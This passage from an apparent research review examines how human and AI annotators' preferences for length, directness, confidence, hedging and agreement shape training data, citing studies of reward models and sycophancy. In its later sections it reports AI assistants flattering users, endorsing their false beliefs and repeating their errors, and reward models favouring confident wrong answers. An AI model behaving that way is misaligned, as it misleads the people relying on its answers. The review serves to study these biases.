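These judges may have noticed padding more than most people would, because they had to justify each choice in writing and the instructions warned that the team would not accept careless work. The padding may also have changed more than the length. In the paper's illustration, a plain sentence about exercise becomes a stiff one about "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", with added details about jogging, cycling and how long to exercise each day. A judge could reject that version for its style or choose it for its details.

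The length people want may also depend on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a longer, more detailed answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. The first example is debatable, because someone who asks for an explanation for a child may want it to be simple rather than long.

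Bu and colleagues also looked at Reddit comments in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Longer comments tended to get higher ratings in forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, but the strength of the link varied between forums. On another dataset, they trained a reward model that could give length more or less weight depending on the question. It predicted people's choices about one percentage point better than an ordinary reward model, which is only modest support for their argument. They separated "length-sensitive" from "length-neutral" examples by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. That division depends on which answer people chose, so it can't show independently that some questions call for longer answers.

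Whether people read or hear an answer may also affect the length they prefer. In these studies they read text on a screen and could skip ahead. Someone listening to a voice assistant can't skim, so a long answer may take more of their time, but none of these studies tested that.

### Information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, explain the usual advantage of longer answers by the information they contain. They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

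quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer that the prompt does not already determine. The team measure it with conditional entropy. In GPT-4's answers, it rose with the number of words. The team conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

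They tested this by having GPT-4 write answers in several styles and compare them with its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. Ordinary answers lost to detailed ones but beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore didn't reward extra length when it added nothing relevant.

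People also judged some of the same answers. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 363 words, the concise ones won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. Asking for a concise answer therefore hurt much more than asking for a detailed one helped. This may be because an ordinary GPT-4 answer already contained most of what people wanted, so a concise version would leave out something they needed, while a detailed version would add material they could do without.

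In a second comparison, the team replaced the ordinary answers with GPT-4 answers written to be closer in length to the ones being tested. The concise answers' win rate rose to 29.6%, and the detailed answers' fell to 56.0%. Differences in length, and other differences that come with them, therefore seem to explain a good part of both results.

The concise answers lost even then, perhaps because the matching was rough. The team sorted answers into ranges of 200 words, so a 40-word answer could still face one of 190 words. The instruction to give only the most crucial points may also have led to answers that left out something a naturally short answer would include. People were asked which answer addressed the question more accurately, which may have led them to value completeness more than they would when reading for themselves.

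Information mass is also an imperfect measure of what people gain from an answer, because entropy measures how much varied material there is, not whether it is true or useful. For example, one HH-RLHF reply claims that mayonnaise is most interesting as a weapon, and that claim would add to the reply's information mass. The formula is also a flexible assumption, because whenever a longer answer contains more information but loses, the loss can be attributed to low desirability. The copying test is more convincing because it depends less on the formula. Repeating an answer obviously makes it longer without adding anything to learn.

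### People and AI judges

AI judges may prefer different lengths than people do. Saito and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. They showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a draw unless it chose the same answer both times. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

Longer blog posts may be better, so the team compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 often agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. A bias score based on the gap between these two agreement rates was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. The team concluded that GPT-4 prefers long answers more than people do.

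But some of that gap would appear even if the second judge were another person with the same taste. Suppose two people each choose the longer answer 60% of the time and agree on 64% of pairs. The second then agrees with the first 70% of the time when the first chose the longer answer, but only 55% of the time when the first chose the shorter one. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, so the researchers could not measure the gap between two people and compare it with GPT-4's.

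MultiPref allows a fairer comparison, because people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues found strengths for "more verbose" of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both sets of crowdworker choices and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo therefore favoured verbose answers almost exactly as strongly as the crowdworkers did, and the experts favoured them less. The team suggest that crowdworkers and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also be better at spotting when extra material is wrong or unnecessary, but we can't tell from the data whether they did.

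Hu and colleagues also compared people with a GPT-4 judge:

| Answers under test | Compared with | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Ordinary answers | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | Ordinary answers | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Concise | Answers of similar length | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | Answers of similar length | 56.0% | 55.4% |

People liked the detailed answers slightly less than GPT-4 did, but they also liked the concise ones less. Both people and GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones about 50 percentage points more often than they preferred concise answers to ordinary ones, so on average GPT-4 did not favour length more than people did.

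The team also describe a case in which people and GPT-4 disagreed. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote more than 500 words about context and nuance. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one that people favoured. The team chose the example to illustrate their point, so it isn't evidence of how common such disagreements are.

The difference is clearer when the extra words add little. In the padding experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and length was one of the two features, out of five, on which they differed most from people.

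AI judges may therefore resemble crowdworkers when a longer answer has more useful content, but miss padding that people notice. They do notice some padding, since GPT-4 marked down answers that repeated the same text three times. The judges in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising subtler padding.

### How someone who dislikes extra words can choose longer answers

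An invented example shows how these results can fit together. Suppose an annotator compares answers to the question about keeping tomatoes in the fridge. Each additional useful fact raises the log-odds of her choosing an answer by 0.5, and each additional 100 words lowers them by 0.2. These log-odds are the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

In some pairs, the longer answer has two more useful facts and 200 more words. The facts add 1.0 to its score and the extra words subtract 0.4, so it is ahead by 0.6 and has a 65% chance of winning. In other pairs, the longer answer has 200 words of padding and no extra facts, so it is behind by 0.4 and has a 40% chance of winning.

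If 80% of the pairs are of the informative kind, the longer answer wins 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40%), even though the annotator counts every extra word against an answer. She accepts the extra words for the facts they add. A researcher who recorded only lengths and winners would wrongly conclude that she likes long answers.

Changing the mix of pairs changes the result even if the annotator's taste stays the same. If 40% of the pairs are informative, longer and shorter answers win about equally often. The longer answer wins 45% of the time if only 20% are informative, and 40% of the time if none are. So surveys of Arena or MultiPref might find a preference for length while an experiment with padded answers finds a preference for brevity, even if the same people judged both. Real annotators also differ from one another, so this is only one way to reconcile the findings.

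The example also shows the limits of adjusting for style. A researcher who estimated the effect of length alone in the set with 80% informative pairs would find a positive effect. If they also adjusted for the number of facts in each answer, they would find the true effect of −0.2 per 100 words. Showdown's adjustment doesn't include the number of facts, so a positive effect of length in its results doesn't show that people enjoy the extra words.

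The annotator in the example can tell a useful fact from padding, but real annotators often can't without checking. If the example's annotator mistook part of the 200 words of padding for one useful fact, the padded answer's chance of winning would rise from 40% to 52%.

Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of information by writing four answers to each question, one for each combination of few or many facts and few or many words, and having people compare all the pairs. Adding a version with false facts would show whether people were rewarding information or only the appearance of it.

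## Direct, confident and witty answers

The one-line answer about tomatoes gives a definite instruction, while the four-paragraph answer says that it depends. Someone who is happy to read four paragraphs could still prefer the short answer for its certainty. To test for this preference, researchers have to control for length when they compare direct answers with evasive ones, and confident answers with hedged ones.

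### Finding features without a list

Findeis and colleagues began with a list of features and had an AI model look for each one. Movva and colleagues wanted to find features that nobody had thought to list. They first turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two answers differ.

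Nobody can read that record directly, so the team train a sparse autoencoder on it. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each record from 32 numbers, called features, using only about four of them for any one pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

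To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of it and writes a short description of how the answers differ. A smaller model then marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. If the marks don't correlate with the feature's real values, the team drop the feature. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset.

The last step is a regression that relates each feature to people's choices:

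P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · d)

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in word count, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the formula includes d, β measures how much the feature matters between answers of equal length. The team convert β into the difference in win rate between answers that have more of the feature than the other answer in the pair and answers that have less. For example, a difference of 36 percentage points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 68% of the time and the other about 32%.

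Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predicted choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The gap was small for Arena but large for HH-RLHF, where the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so the list is missing most of what decides a choice in that dataset. The team also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written down. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the roughly four features active in a pair matched the annotator's reason, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This second check is weaker because annotators' explanations are unreliable, as PRISM showed.

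The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their results concern advice, opinions and creative requests. The results can't show what happens when the direct answer is wrong.

### How much directness helps

Direct, on-topic answers did better in most of the datasets, but the size of the advantage depended on what the other answer did instead. These are some of the features that Movva and colleagues found, with length held constant:

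| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Difference in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, without turning to ethical or social critique | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
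| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |

The largest figure, from Community Alignment, partly reflects relevance, because some of the answers written to represent diverse values strayed from the question. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or thrift shopping. The chosen one suggested a black tuxedo. Annotators who prefer the tuxedo want an answer to their question, and they might have been just as happy with a tentative one. In the same dataset, answers that said "it depends" did no worse than definitive recommendations. This is the closest evidence on the two answers about tomatoes,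 and it doesn't show that annotators would favour the one-line answer for its certainty.

Arena visitors seem to penalise evasion more than they reward bluntness. Answers lost 31 points for refusing a request and 21 for noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals. Features that describe plain directness had small effects in opposite directions. Answers gained 5 points for skipping the pleasantries but lost 6 for sticking to the task without commentary or small talk. The team tested each feature separately, so the penalty for noncommittal framing may partly reflect refusals.

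Reddit voters showed the clearest preference for directness, but they also favoured long, detailed explanations and personal anecdotes by 29 points. A comment apparently needed to get to the point or tell a good story to win.

In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points. Declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14, and answering only "yes" lowered it by 32. These participants wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking sides too firmly, so annotators don't prefer confident answers in every kind of conversation.

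Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and their regression controls only for length. The apparent preference for directness may therefore reflect better advice in the more direct answers.

### Jokes

To compare the same feature across datasets, the team had an AI model mark which answer in each pair made a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice. Such jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. The effect on Reddit is probably small. The most similar feature that the method found on its own in the Reddit data, a joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance, raised the win rate by only 3 points, and a curt, dismissive quip lowered it by 3.

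The difference may come from how the voters judged answers. Reddit voters are partly there to be entertained and Arena visitors use their own criteria, while Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to pick the more helpful reply. This is conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in who or what wrote the answers.

These features all describe jokes made instead of an answer. A chatbot is more likely to joke while giving useful advice, and these results don't show whether people would choose good advice with a joke over the same advice without one.

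### Uncertainty and clarifying questions

The HH-RLHF feature with the 14-point penalty covers both answers that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not certain, but I think the cold dulls the flavour", and answers that avoid the question, such as "I don't know much about tomatoes". Annotators have good reason to reject the second kind, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid both.

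In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets used to train models on human preferences and concluded that annotators are biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

They also tested how people use these expressions. In the first experiment, 25 participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of an AI assistant's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after either a confident opening or a plain one, such as "The answer is", and looked it up about 90% of the time after a hedged one. People therefore treat a plain statement much as they treat "I'm certain", so a model that drops its hedges will sound sure even if it never says it is.

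In a second experiment, new participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half the assistant's answers were wrong, so participants could only finish ahead by paying attention to its hedges. For one group, the assistant gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. This group scored lower in those rounds and continued to do so after the assistant's tone became reliable again.

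The hedges were useful to the people playing this game, but annotators tend to vote against them, possibly because a hedge gives the reader more work. A player who reads "I think it's" has to look up the capital, and an annotator who reads it may find the answer unfinished next to one without a hedge.

The evidence on clarifying questions is less consistent. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking such questions raised the win rate by 7 points, and in PRISM, asking a follow-up question lowered it by 5. But HH-RLHF annotators also favoured replies that ended with a generic question such as "Anything else?" by 8 points. They favoured replies with specific details, a feature that included targeted questions, by 6. On Reddit, comments that asked no follow-up questions did 9 points worse. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but together the results don't show a general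 dislike of being asked questions.

Comparisons also put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. HH-RLHF annotators chose between two replies before the conversation continued. A question might have led to a much better answer on the next turn, but they had to judge it against a reply that already gave some advice.

### Confidence and perceived accuracy

A confident answer may win because people like its tone or because they think it is more likely to be right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the second explanation in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by changing how the answers sounded. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who were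 told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

| Tone requested | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
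| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. Crowdworkers marked errors most often in the cautious answers and least often in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones.

The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages match 6 answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the real error rates may not have differed much between tones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' result is stronger because it rests on many more answers. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, even though the researchers found no sign that the cautious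 answers contained more errors. If anything, the cautious answers contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

In another part of the study, the team showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different request, and told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked factual errors in these answers more often. This is better evidence of a halo effect than the correlated ratings in PRISM, because pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't make it less accurate.

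A separate group scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a third group thought the answers were, and the cautious answers scored lowest. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may simply seem more assertive. Their instructions to the models also changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode said it didn't know much about the drink and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, so anyone who wanted sloe gin would mark that answer down for its content.

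In a first set of answers, the team found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most and that factual errors lowered them much less. This result may understate how much people care about accuracy, because the marks came from crowdworkers, who seem to miss most factual errors.

### When the annotators are clinicians

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) conclude that even clinicians may sometimes reward persuasive medical answers over safer ones, and that their preferences are a poor guide to safety. More than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries compared answers to medical questions from 13 models without knowing which model had written which. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative rating meant that an answer could mislead someone or was unsafe.

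The individual choices give limited support to that conclusion. In 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, the clinician rated the chosen answer as less harmless than the rejected one in only 4.0%, and as less accurate in 2.1%. The team put more weight on how often the chosen answer was *no better* than the other, which was 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy. But most of these were ties, and a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to choose between them for some other reason, which is reasonable.

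With ties excluded, clinicians chose the answer they rated as more harmless about 93% of the time, and the one they rated as more accurate about 97% of the time. The halo effect may have raised these figures, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different groups of features explained the choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 is no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551. The team call the first group surface features, but in medicine completeness also affects safety, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is less safe. A model with all the features scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily in what they explain.

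Whether an answer refused the request or escalated the case explained almost nothing about clinicians' choices. Clinicians rarely had a cautious answer to choose, so this result doesn't show that they were indifferent to caution. When the team split the cases into short and long descriptions, fewer than 2% of answers in either half refused, and fewer than 2% escalated. Answers to the long descriptions were hardly any more cautious, although 39% were rated inaccurate, compared with 24% for the short ones. The team didn't test whether a confident tone predicted choices, so the study can't show that confidence swayed clinicians.

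The ranking of models fits the paper's title better. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and this failure rate, but its figures for twelve models give about −0.06, which is almost no relationship. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because the models answered different questions. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, where their failure rates ranged from 35% to 53%, while others saw only text.

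### When the direct answer is better

Annotators who choose direct answers are often right to do so. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a good judge should rank answers to a factual question:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

By this standard, an annotator is biased if she rejects a correct answer for a wrong one because the correct one is hedged, or if both answers are wrong and she prefers the more confident one. She is not biased if both are correct and she prefers the more direct one.

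Fein and colleagues tested five recent reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and leaving the rest of the content the same. All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The result doesn't show how large the effect would be in human annotators, but the comparison is cleaner than those in the human studies because only the hedge changed.

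How much a reader loses when a model stops hedging depends on how well the hedges matched its mistakes and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. As in Zhou and colleagues' game, the reader gains a point for relying on a right answer, loses one for relying on a wrong answer, and scores nothing for looking the answer up. If the model never hedges, she relies on every answer and scores 80 − 20 = 60. If it hedges on 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, she looks up those 25 and scores 70 − 5 = 65 on the rest. If it hedges on 25 answers at random, she avoids only about 5 of the wrong ones and scores about 60 − 15 = 45.

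In this example, good hedges help a little and random ones hurt, so a reader with everyday questions might reasonably prefer a model that just answers. If the penalty for each mistake were five points instead of one, as it might be in medicine, the model that never hedged would score 80 − 100 = −20, and the model with good hedges would score 70 − 25 = 45.

An annotator comparing two answers can't tell whether the model hedges more when it is wrong, because that pattern only shows across many answers. If the question is the capital of Vanuatu and the answers are "It's Port Vila" and "I'm not certain, but maybe it's Port Vila", she should choose the first, since Port Vila is correct. But if she doesn't know the capital and doesn't check, she will probably also choose the confident answer when both name the wrong city.

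## Agreement and criticism

Suppose the person asking about tomatoes says she keeps hers in the fridge because the cold brings out the flavour. She also pastes in a short guide to storing vegetables that she wrote for her neighbours and asks for comments. A chatbot could be agreeable in three ways. It could endorse her claim and say that cold does improve tomatoes. It could praise her work and call the guide clear and thoughtful. Or it could leave out criticism, suggesting a better title and saying nothing about the tomatoes.

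Praise and agreement don't always go together, since a reply can praise the guide and still correct the mistake in it. Agreement can also be appropriate. If she had written that cold dulls the flavour, a good answer would have agreed with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore studies inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. It also names the opposite mistake, inappropriate pushback, in which a model strongly challenges a valid claim. An annotator who picks the more agreeable answer has made an error only if the user was wrong or had no good grounds for what she said.

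### Where the account comes from

The best-known evidence that human choices teach models to be sycophantic comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team first tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said she liked it or had written it. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could identify the real poet when asked. Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so the team then examined whether human preferences were a cause.

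They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. They then fitted a regression to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight that best explains the choices when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

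No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with an advantage on just one feature would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, even when the team left out a sixth of the data or dropped other features from the regression. In some of these checks, sounding authoritative predicted choices better than matching did. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so an answer that endorsed a user's false belief gained from the match but lost from being untrue.

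The belief-matching feature covers a lot of agreement that nobody would object to, and none of the features measured praise. GPT-4 labelled which answer better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. If someone asks for dinner ideas without meat, a lentil curry matches their preferences better than a steak, and annotators ought to choose it. The regression includes relevance as a separate feature, which removes some of this overlap but probably not all.

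### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave them, from easy ones, such as "an object at rest has no energy", to hard ones, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each misconception, they used a model to generate 4,096 answers that agreed with the user. They then compared the answer that a reward model scored highest with a bare correction written by a person and with a fuller correction that explained the error.

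The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates any preference for agreement, because the sycophantic answers had been selected for high scores and the bare corrections gave no explanation. Fuller corrections usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, although the sycophantic answers still scored higher about 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

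Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the sycophantic answers and the fuller corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging someone else's conversation, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement unless they held the same misconception. When they chose the sycophantic answer, they probably did so because they couldn't tell which answer was right. Their mistakes resemble those of the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who missed factual errors in assertive answers, and are weak evidence of whether people like to be flattered.

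Sharma and colleagues concluded that human choices are probably one of several causes of sycophancy. When they used the reward model to select answers or to train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, mostly at Meta, examined conversations from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment in which the user had made at least one claim. A language model gave each claim a label, such as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, and then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If a user writing a guide says that cold improves tomatoes, "Cold actually dulls the flavour" would score 0 and "You're right" would score 6. A reply that discussed only the guide's title would count as an omission and score 4.

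Their main measure is a win–loss margin:

margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
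| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, and they pull the margin towards zero however strong the preference in the remaining pairs. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes ties. On that measure, annotators in HH-RLHF and visitors to Arena favoured the more agreeable answer equally often, while Community Alignment's annotators barely favoured it. The direction was the same in all three datasets with two other AI graders.

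The team then split the results by the kind of claim:

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

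In HH-RLHF, the margin is much smaller when the user is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter than when she is right about a fact, as one would expect from careful annotators. On Arena, the margin is larger when she is wrong. Some of these groups may be small, since the team required only that each have more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, sampling error would be about 13 points in either direction.

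Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They support this with a simpler measure that records only whether each answer agreed inappropriately. Preferred answers agreed inappropriately slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

These gaps are small largely because the two answers seldom differed in whether they agreed inappropriately. In 15% of HH-RLHF pairs, only one answer did, and annotators chose it 58% of the time, almost the same as the 59% for agreement in general. They therefore don't seem to have resisted agreement much more when it was inappropriate. On Arena, the answers differed in 20% of pairs, and the one that agreed inappropriately won 55% of the time. In Community Alignment, it won 50% of the time.

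Annotators also disliked unjustified criticism. When only one answer pushed back against a valid claim, that answer won 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 39% in Community Alignment and 26% on Arena. Some of the annotators' apparent aversion to criticism is therefore a justified rejection of mistaken criticism.

The grader's mistakes make these comparisons less precise. It matched human labels on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99. An error rate of 7% or 8% matters when only 13% to 20% of pairs differ in whether an answer agreed inappropriately. Random errors would pull the win rates towards 50%, understating any real preference. Systematic errors could push the rates either way. For example, if the grader labelled a false claim valid, it would count agreement with that claim as appropriate.

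### The annotator's role

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between the datasets to the annotators' role in each. A visitor to Arena may simply pick the answer she likes. A crowdworker for HH-RLHF plays the part of a user and judges helpfulness. A Community Alignment annotator takes part in a project about values and may think more carefully about what an answer endorses.

The figures for stakes partly fit this account. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the margin fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% on Arena. People asked to judge helpfulness may hesitate to reward agreement that could cause harm, while nobody asks Arena visitors to consider such harm.

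The margin also varied with users' openness to feedback. Among valid claims on Arena, it was 21.8% when users seemed to want validation or sounded defensive, and 13.4% when they invited criticism. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment had similar differences. In all three datasets, annotators usually wrote the prompts themselves, so users who don't want criticism are often the ones judging the responses.

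The instructions fit the account less well, because Community Alignment told annotators to give only their personal opinion, which is close to what Arena visitors do without being told. Another possible explanation is that one Llama model wrote all of Community Alignment's answers, while the two answers on Arena usually come from different models. On Arena, the more agreeable answer may therefore also come from the better model.

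Movva and colleagues found that refusals are unpopular on Arena, which may explain some of Arena's 23.4% margin on invalid moral claims. When a user defends something unethical, the less agreeable answer may be a refusal, and visitors may reject it because it doesn't help them. This is conjecture, because neither team separated refusals from corrections in these conversations. Researchers could test the role explanation by giving the same pairs to three groups of people, each following a different dataset's instructions.

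### Whether the two studies conflict

The two teams' results are close on HH-RLHF, the only dataset both analysed. Sharma and colleagues estimated that no single feature, including a match with the user's beliefs, would raise an answer's win rate above about 56% if the other features were equal. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures, the more agreeable answer had a win rate of 59%, but other features were not held equal. The teams measured different things, so the similarity may be partly luck, but these results are no reason to think either team is wrong.

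The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Sharma and colleagues asked whether the data encouraged sycophancy at all, and found that it did to some extent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether people generally prefer agreement, and found that it depends on the dataset and the claim. Their main evidence against a general preference comes from the Community Alignment dataset, which three of them helped create, so an independent analysis would be useful.

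Neither study shows that agreement itself caused the choices. An agreeable answer may also be longer, more fluent or more willing to do what the user asked. The misconception experiment comes closest to a controlled test, but its answers also differed in many other ways.

### Comfort and tact

Many conversations contain no checkable claim. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study personal advice using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. In one example, someone asked whether they were wrong to leave their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o said they were not and commended their intention to clean up, while a Reddit user told them to take the rubbish home.

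Eight models' answers to open-ended questions offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human answers. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for human answers. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models' answers sided with that person 42% of the time on average.

The team also looked for these behaviours in preference data on 1,404 advice queries. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as suggestions in place of commands. They were no more likely than rejected answers to accept the user's framing, or to recommend only ways of coping where a real change was needed. In this sample, people preferred gentler wording, but there was no sign on these measures that they wanted weaker advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, citing a later version of the work that covers four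 datasets, describe the differences between preferred and rejected answers as small.

*FIGS* (2026), which presents a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticises Cheng and colleagues' measure for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one experiment, a model wrote cold replies designed to score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. These replies passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate check for calibrated validation. Someone who feels anxious because a friend hasn't texted back may need some reassurance, and an annotator can reasonably prefer a reply that gives it.

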